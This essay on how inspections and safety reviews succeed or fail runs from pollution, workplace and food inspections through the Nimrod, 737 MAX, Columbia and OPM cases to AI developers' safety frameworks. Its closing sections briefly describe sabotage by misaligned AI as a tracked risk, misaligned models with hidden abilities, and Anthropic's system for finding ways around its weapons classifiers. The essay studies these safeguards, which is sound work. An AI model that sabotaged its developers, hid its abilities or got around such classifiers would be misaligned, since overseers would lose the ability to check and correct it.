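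In the working-paper version by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, so a count of inspections would have made the programme look like a success. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, which bear most of the costs of regulation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. Many of the extra visits probably ended with a citation that the plant could safely ignore.

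The regulator had also been choosing its visits fairly well. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it depends partly on their model's assumptions. They also say that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

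Random visits are the best way to estimate how common a fault is, but a visit usually does more good at a site that someone already suspects. A central office needs both kinds of visit, because if it visits only suspected sites, it won't notice when a site it trusts gets worse.

### Injuries at work

Inspections had a clearer effect in California, where the state's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The study tracked changes over time in both groups, according to the US Department of Labor's review.

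In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (the costs of insuring and paying injured workers). The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. But with about 400 workplaces in each group, they could have missed a small loss of jobs.

If the two main figures are exact, the average cost of an injury fell by about 19%, which suggests that inspections prevented serious injuries at least as well as minor ones. This is weak evidence, because a few very expensive injuries can change the total a lot.

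It isn't clear why random visits helped in California but did so little in India. One possible reason is that a manager can put a guard on a saw the same day, while a plant that pollutes heavily may need new equipment.

### Whether inspectors agree

A central office also needs its inspectors to apply one code the same way, and they often don't. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) collects examples from across American government. In New York City, restaurants once failed inspection at 28 violation points. Some inspectors averaged 15 points and others 50, although the city assigned them to restaurants at random. Businesses notice such differences, and in slides from AFDO (2020), an association of food and drug officials, inspection staff in King County, Washington, name "less gaming the system" as one reason to care about consistency.

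Ho tested a remedy with the health department of Seattle and King County, which inspects about 11,000 food businesses. For 16 weeks, a randomly chosen half of the food inspectors spent one day a week working in pairs. The two inspectors scored the same kitchen separately, then compared and discussed their answers. The inspectors also met every week to go through difficult cases, and the department wrote new guidance and training for the items that caused the most disagreement.

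*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the two inspectors cited major violations differently on 60% of the joint visits. (Elias managed the county's food programme.) The inspectors had seen the same conditions and agreed about the risks to food, but they disagreed about how the code applied. Disagreement about any single item may have been much rarer, since an inspector scores many items on each visit. If a form had 25 major items and two inspectors disagreed about each of them only 3.6% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item on 60% of their forms. But one item can decide whether a restaurant close to the pass mark passes.

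Ho then looked at more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had made on their own. Inspectors who had taken part in the peer review recorded 17% to 19% more violations, and they seemed to differ less from one another. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

The county later used peer review for all its food inspectors, although Ho and Elias say that the inspectors still differed substantially. The county's new restaurant ratings partly adjust for these differences. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes how the system uses several inspections and compares each restaurant with others in the same inspector's area, so that a restaurant isn't rated lower because its inspector is strict.

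Peer review helped American patent examiners less than it helped food inspectors. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* reports an experiment in which 336 scientific experts agreed to comment on patent applications over three years. The examiners searched more widely and initially granted fewer applications, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier writers had expected. The patent experts sent in written comments from outside, whereas the food inspectors talked through their disagreements with a colleague, which may explain part of the difference.

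The King County trial doesn't show whether fewer customers fell ill. The county did measure illness when it introduced the restaurant ratings, phasing them in so that researchers could compare areas with and without them. After 18 months, Ho and Elias report, the ratings had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospital stays. Independent inspectors, who didn't share their findings with the restaurants, saw no appreciable change in risky food handling either. But the county's own inspectors cited fewer critical violations, apparently because they had become more reluctant to write up a violation once it could affect the rating on a restaurant's door.

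### Rare disasters

In most of the checks that worked, the reviewers had some independence from the people under review, and a bad result had some consequence. In Gujarat and King County, someone also compared the reviewers' judgements with a second opinion. The weaker results fit this pattern, since the neighbourhood heads who handed out comment forms weren't independent, and many of the extra inspections in India had little consequence. But nobody has tested these features separately, and the restaurant ratings suggest that higher stakes can make inspectors more lenient if nobody re-checks their work.

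None of these researchers measured the effect of inspections on rare disasters, and they would have struggled to. Suppose that one workplace in 1,000 has a fatal explosion each year and that inspections halve the risk. Among 409 uninspected workplaces, the number in the California study, there would be about one explosion every two and a half years. Researchers would need roughly 50 explosions in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, so the study would take about 120 years.

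Researchers can study common faults instead and assume that whatever reduces them also reduces disasters. This is reasonable when the faults and the disasters have the same cause, as with skipped oxygen tests and deaths from lack of oxygen. But if the rules leave out a hazard, such as the tank company's hydrogen sulphide, inspections might increase the danger by drawing attention away from it. Something like this may have happened in Java, where officials stole less from the accounts but perhaps gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

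The evidence about the reviewers themselves is easier to apply, because an organisation can test how well they detect problems without waiting for a disaster. In a discussion of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Ho cites a study of forty inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. With one visit a year, an inspector who detects 10% of violations would take nine and a half years on average to find a given violation, compared with 14 months for an inspector who detects 60%.

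## Why do reviews pass work that later fails?

An inspector who detects one violation in ten will pass a lot of bad work, but several well-known failures got past reviewers who had expertise and time. Public inquiries later obtained the documents and questioned the people who signed them, so we know a good deal about what each reviewer saw and why they approved the work anyway.

### Paperwork in place of analysis

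On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the government's inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

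An earlier safety review had already listed this hazard. Since 2002, British military rules had required each type of aircraft to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

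BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work in 2004, according to the inquiry's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both groups. The inquiry found that the company deliberately didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later rated H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ signed without having read any of them. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

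The safety case also contained errors that anyone who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which the regulator wrote partly to prevent a repeat, lists several. The safety case said the area around the pipe had a fire detection and suppression system, but there wasn't one. It said the pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in the late 1980s. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that few people at the Nimrods' home base even knew there was a safety case.

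Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. In the inquiry's most likely explanation, nothing on the aircraft broke. Fuel overflowed from a valve during refuelling and reached a pipe, and both parts were working as designed. A compliance review of that morning's maintenance would have found nothing wrong.

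The sociologist of accounting Michael Power described a general version of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can rarely examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its system for controlling the work. The organisation responds by producing procedures and records that make this system easy to check. Outsiders are reassured that an audit happened, and they tend to demand more auditing when something goes wrong. An organisation can therefore become easier to audit without becoming safer. The tank company's monthly figure of 98% signed forms is an example.

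Power's argument fits the Nimrod well, but the Java road experiment is evidence against a strong version of it. The prospect of an audit reduced missing spending there, even though the auditors found mostly procedural faults. So even an audit of paperwork can make people behave better if they don't know what it will uncover. Haddon-Cave, who wasn't replying to Power, also defends safety cases, the method that failed on the Nimrod. He calls them "invaluable" when people use them to think about risks, and blames the way the military had come to produce them. Power's critique is probably best read, then, as a warning about what auditors choose to look at.

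That warning was already familiar when the Nimrod safety case was under way. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Small businesses have the same problem. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with a butcher's food-safety plan. The plan listed a physically impossible cooling speed for his meat and left out products he bought in, and mistakes in handling those products caused an outbreak of illness. Inspectors had seen the plan and missed both problems.

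Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases back inside the Ministry, making them much shorter and giving a major role to the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), and created an independent regulator for military aviation.

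The results have been mixed. The new name didn't catch on, and the regulator's manual still uses "safety case". The manual also says that safety cases are all too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* for 2014–15 gave only "limited assurance" of air safety, the second-lowest of four grades on the scale in use today. In the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), the RAF's Air Command reached "moderate" for safety, one grade higher, while five of the eight defence organisations in the summary table remained at "limited". The same report criticises an "over-reliance on governance activity as a proxy for effective risk control", which is close to Haddon-Cave's complaint 17 years earlier.

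### Reviewers who work for the company

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, but many of the people who approved parts of the Boeing 737 MAX for the American government were Boeing employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new design, may authorise a manufacturer's staff to check the design against federal rules and approve it for the agency. Boeing had roughly 1,500 such employees. They acted for the FAA in signing approvals, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

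The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed this way, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, as Levin reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020).

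The FAA's reviewers assessed a weaker version of MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing first described MCAS as able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. By late 2016, the FAA had also delegated almost nine in ten of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's own authorised staff.

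In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay that could have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the test and none of them reported it to the agency, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure.

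The FAA has good reasons to delegate the work instead of doing it itself. It has delegated in some form for decades, during which flying became far safer. The people who best understand a new flight control system also usually work for the company that designed it. Not every mistake came from delegation. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" alongside the failures of Boeing's engineers and managers.

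Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses for this work. It also makes companies disclose safety-critical information, bans managers from interfering, and limits delegation of new and critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them. These rules address the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat experiment, although Boeing still pays the reviewers.

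In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised staff to reduce the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish those staff through their salary or layoff ranking. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. That was a manufacturing fault, so it isn't much of a test of the new certification rules, but it delayed the return of Boeing's other delegated powers.

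In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to test delegation, because the agency can compare what the two groups find on similar aircraft. The FAA also renewed Boeing's general authority for three years in 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees still approve Boeing designs on the government's behalf.

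### Schedule pressure and accepted faults

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that NASA had known for more than twenty years that the tank shed foam. The shuttle's design requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but cameras had recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

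Engineers treated foam damage to the shuttle's tiles as a safety problem on early flights, but gradually came to see it as a maintenance job as the shuttle kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same pattern in a study of the earlier Challenger disaster and called it the "normalisation of deviance". Each departure from the rules that does no harm makes people more willing to accept the next. In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam hit one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers assigned someone to study it but didn't classify it as an anomaly that they had to resolve before the next launch.

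NASA's shuttle managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the days. If they had declared the shuttle's foam loss a serious problem, they would have had to stop flying until someone solved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the deadline influenced how managers judged the foam, though it didn't claim that anyone knowingly sacrificed lives to meet it.

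While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, and managers either cancelled the requests or let them lapse. An analysis of the foam's impact on the wing relied on a computer model whose test data came from pieces of foam about 400 times smaller. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly stayed silent. Their budget came from the shuttle programme whose decisions they were supposed to question.

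Another warning sign was that NASA had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. Each one may have been reasonable when somebody signed it, but few people could have known how all 3,233 together affected the safety of a launch.

The Nimrod had similar problems. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave devoted most of a chapter to the resemblance. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had stopped causing alarm, and the pressure on the aircraft's managers came from the budget. Another chapter of his report, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes an order to cut military support costs by 20% in about five years. The Ministry also stopped doing full airworthiness audits during this time.

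In 1998, a review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few experienced people and was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". It asked managers to watch closely for falling safety standards. Officials dismissed the concerns as "crew-room level" and emotive. A central office will often hear staff complaints described this way, and sometimes the description will be accurate. But ten years later, after 14 people had died, Haddon-Cave visited the base and heard many of the same complaints.

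The Columbia board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have the sole power to grant waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up in 2005 and soon reorganised it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. People in these lines can take a disagreement to the head of the agency without going through the project's managers.

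In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both refused to support the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't take it further, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle suffered damage on the way up. The shuttle flew and landed safely. The reform had made the safety staff state their objection openly and made one named person responsible for overriding it, though it hadn't given the staff a veto.

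NASA's record of 22 shuttle missions without a loss after Columbia is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of flying 22 more without a loss.

### A score that becomes the target

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who dispute government decisions about their benefits. It began to score its own accuracy in fiscal year 1998, according to *Veterans' Benefits* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each year, a team of lawyers checked a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before it went out.

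On paper, this review looks good. The reviewers were full-time specialists who chose cases at random and caught mistakes before they did harm. The Board claimed 94% accuracy while issuing 85,000 decisions in a year (Medical Xpress, *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, 2019).

A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to a federal court, which overturned or sent back more than 70% of the Board decisions it considered. The Board's 94% accuracy score could still be right, because most veterans never go to court and those who do probably have the strongest cases. But if 94% of 85,000 decisions were correct, only about 5,100 were wrong. If veterans took 6,000 of the year's decisions to court and it sent back 75% of them, that would be 4,500 faulty decisions, nearly all the errors the score allows for, from just 7% of the cases. The court might also fault decisions that the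 Board's reviewers would have accepted, which would explain part of the gap but make the score less useful to a veteran.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, tested the programme in a better way. The Board had picked drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. If the reviewers were catching the errors that mattered, fewer of the reviewed decisions should have failed in court. The study had data on nearly 600,000 cases, of which perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 had been reviewed, so it could have detected quite a small benefit. It found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

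The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme's design was probably to blame. Its goals of measuring accuracy and reducing the number of cases that came back from court conflicted. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the score the Board reported, so the Board had a reason to count few. One of the researchers, David Ames, used to run the office that did the reviews. He called the score "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" and thought the lawyers could have spent their time reducing errors. Ho and Marcus add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme left Congress with no meaningful measure of performance.

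A measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve the measure itself, which economists often call Goodhart's law. The Board was also under pressure to clear its backlog. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study, describes how three federal agencies struggled for years to balance the number of decisions against their quality, and were never quite clear about what their quality checks were for.

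According to a later GAO review, the Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month, but it now also monitors what happens to its decisions in court. This is an improvement because the court's rulings don't depend on how leniently the Board reviews its own work. But the GAO found that the Board still hadn't fully assessed why its most common errors happen. Nobody appears to have tested whether veterans now get better decisions.

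Other organisations could copy the researchers' method cheaply. A central office that picks work for review at random and records what it picked can later compare how the reviewed and unreviewed work turned out. A tank company, for example, could count repeat repairs among reviewed and unreviewed maintenance jobs. If the two groups don't differ after a few thousand jobs, the reviewers are probably catching the wrong things or nobody is acting on their findings.

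### Findings that stay open

Reviewers sometimes describe a problem correctly and report it to the right person, but nothing happens. The US Office of Personnel Management runs human resources for the federal government and at the time also held the government's background-check files, which cover matters such as debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Its inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in the agency's information security every year since 2007. In November 2014 he reported that 11 of its 47 major computer systems were running without a valid security authorisation. None of the 47 required staff to log in with their government identity card. He recommended that the director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but the agency kept them running.

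Hackers were already inside OPM's network, and in 2015 the agency announced that they had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. They got in with a contractor's login details, which would have been much less useful if the systems had also required an identity card. Auditors had correctly reported this weakness for years, but each report only recommended a fix that the agency could put off until the next one.

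The breach sped things up, but less than one might expect. In November 2018, the GAO reported in *OPM Has Implemented Many of GAO's 80 Recommendations, but Over One-Third Remain Open* that 51 were complete and 29 were still open. By then the agency had suffered one of the most damaging thefts of government records in American history, so it must have known the problem was real.

Britain's military, which has several regulators that can issue orders, also has trouble closing findings. The Defence Safety Authority began the year to March 2026 with 467 open recommendations from accident investigations, added 51, closed 124 and ended with 394. At that pace, the backlog would take more than five years to clear. Open enforcement actions, which are orders to fix a specific problem, rose from 35 to 44 because the Authority issued 20 and closed 11. One order to the Navy has been open since 2021.

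These totals don't measure how serious each item is, so a fall of 73 could mean that organisations fixed the dangerous problems or only the easy ones. The Defence Safety Authority attributes some of the delay to fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design and fund, and says findings tend to recur where nobody clearly owns the risk. A corrective action therefore needs a deadline and an owner with a budget.

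Problems found in reviews get fixed faster when leaving them open has consequences for somebody. In the same year, the aviation regulator halted all crewed flying at one RAF unit because of weaknesses in its safety arrangements. The Authority also credits steady enforcement and attention from senior leaders for measurable improvement in the submarine fleet, which it had criticised the year before. The OPM's inspector general had suggested something similar, but he could only recommend that the agency switch off its systems, which would have disrupted its own work.

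### Reviews that nobody studies

All of these cases except the veterans' one came to light because something terrible happened. Inquiries study disasters, and a review that prevents one usually leaves little trace beyond a late delivery and some frustration among managers. Even the 1998 warning about the Nimrod would probably still be sitting unnoticed in a file if XV230 had landed safely. The published investigations of the 2026 AI agent incidents also began after something went wrong.

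This makes it hard to tell which warning signs matter. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programmes have a long list of open findings and 2% of them fail, while 1% of the other 700 fail. That gives six failures in the first group and seven in the second. Inquiries into all 13 failures would find a long list in six of them, but readers could not tell whether that was unusual. The inquiries would also leave out the 294 programmes that had a long list and did not fail. In this example a long list doubles the risk of failure, but studying only the failures could not show it.

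An organisation can reduce the problem by recording its successes. Each time a review delays or changes a piece of work, the organisation could note what the reviewer saw and what the team thinks would have happened otherwise. The team's view is a guess that reviewers will be tempted to exaggerate, but the rest is fact. Choosing cases at random is better where there are enough of them, as at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Until more organisations do one or the other, the early signs below are reasons to look more closely but can't be used to predict a failure.

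| Cause | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork in place of analysis | The people who do the work have never seen the safety document | Write it with them, keep it short, and check its claims against the real equipment |
| Reviewers who depend on the reviewed | Reviewers report pressure, or the regulator learns of bad test results late | Let the regulator approve the reviewers and keep new or critical features for itself |
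| Schedule pressure and accepted faults | The same fault keeps recurring and each safe outcome serves as the excuse for the next | Give control of waivers to people with no responsibility for schedule or cost |
| A score that becomes the target | The internal score stays high while outside results are poor | Compare reviewed and unreviewed work on an outcome that the team doesn't control |
| Findings that stay open | The same finding appears in several reports in a row | Fund the repair, and stop the activity if the deadline passes |

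## What do AI developers' safety frameworks require?

An AI developer's safety framework serves the same purpose as the tank company's oxygen rule, but AI developers have had too few accidents to work out a limit from past injuries. Their frameworks instead describe a dangerous ability that a future model might have, how staff will test for it, and what the company will do if a model has it.

### The common structure

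A framework begins with a list of risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or irreparable.

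Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Each risk has one or more capability thresholds. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

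Staff then test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Each test has a cutoff score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. It treats any one result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

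If a model reaches a threshold, the company needs safeguards. Some guard against malicious users, for example by refusing dangerous requests or detecting them afterwards. Others limit what a misaligned model could do. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Senior executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough, usually on the advice of an internal group. The company then publishes an account of the tests and safeguards, with some details removed.

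The companies also borrow from one another. In its framework's footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and compares its own internal reports with Anthropic's. This may be why the frameworks have such similar structures, though their wording differs.

### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Three companies describe their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as follows. Google DeepMind's entry comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

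| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model adds | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keeps or improves its current protections |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats | Puts safeguards in place before release and security controls during development |
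| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale | Makes a safety case before release and strengthens security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | A substitute for a world-leading specialist | Extends its current protections to more uses |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production process without a human | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

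In Kaplow's terms, most of these are standards, because staff settle the hard question only once the model exists. Suppose that 30% of novices who use a model complete a harmless practice task, and 20% of those who don't. The difference could easily be chance with 20 people in each group, but would clearly be real with 400. Even then, OpenAI's framework doesn't settle whether ten points is "meaningful". Its final determination rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

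The frameworks define the comparison point more exactly. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a company instead compared each model with the one before it, ten models in a row could each add 10% more help without any of them seeming dangerous, even though the last would provide about 2.6 times the original help.

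Anthropic also narrows the judgement in its footnotes. The well-funded team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The specialist is one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind. Staff still have to judge whether a model can "functionally substitute" for such a specialist, and they can't test that by asking it to build a weapon.

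The requirements for safeguards are just as uneven. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, at least as robust as the first version it used. A reviewer could check this by attacking both versions. OpenAI sets a standard, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. But a critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text hardly mentions how much assurance safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

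The critic is mostly right, although OpenAI's staff do have to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum result for each safeguard. So a reviewer has to judge these targets as well as check that staff met them, as with the plans that sites write under management-based regulation.

The clearest rules concern the order of events. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level before the safeguards are ready, and at the Critical level it must also protect the model during development. An outsider with a dated record of decisions could check whether the company followed that order.

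Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases its rules on particular catastrophes that a model could help someone carry out. Meta must stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes, and must not release a model that would help significantly but not be enough to enable one.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains an unusually exact rule. In tests, its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, which include requests for help with biological weapons. Checking compliance is easy, but the number may not keep the risk low. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one answer. A real attacker could do better by learning from each refusal.

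### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. Early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied them to thresholds. If a model reached a threshold, the company needed the matching safeguards before going ahead. In its notes on version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

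By early 2026 the thresholds had become harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect two weeks later.

For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it expects to meet both lists for known chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry make theft very difficult even for well-resourced attackers, which is roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research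 organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections at that threshold and share information about the most worrying threats with policymakers.

The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must explain what risk remains after safeguards and whether the models' benefits justify it. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models would pose much the same risk anyway. It must also report when its practices later differ from those it described. Outside experts review some of these reports.

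Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of this kind of argument. It divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reader can challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. This is an advantage over a list of test scores if somebody does challenge the claims, but nobody did so with the Nimrod's safety case.

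The third addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress publicly. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes one completed goal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. On 19 October 2026 it reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The goal is a good one because it has a deadline and a comparison. But Anthropic assessed the result itself,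 and matching the bounty hunters doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

Other goals were easier to meet. One was to launch several ambitious security projects, and Anthropic marked it as achieved in April, once the projects had started. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals, which will make it easier to tell whether the projects work.

### Why the company gave up acting alone

Anthropic says it rewrote its framework because of a collective action problem, in which one developer acting alone may achieve little because the result depends on what they all do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

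The argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two careless developers each add one percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds 0.2 points. If the careful one pauses, its 0.2 points disappear, but its customers move to the other two, which may also feel less pressure to improve. The pause makes the world less safe only if each rival's risk rises by more than a tenth. The policy doesn't estimate this effect, which would be very hard to measure, and each developer can believe that it is the careful one.

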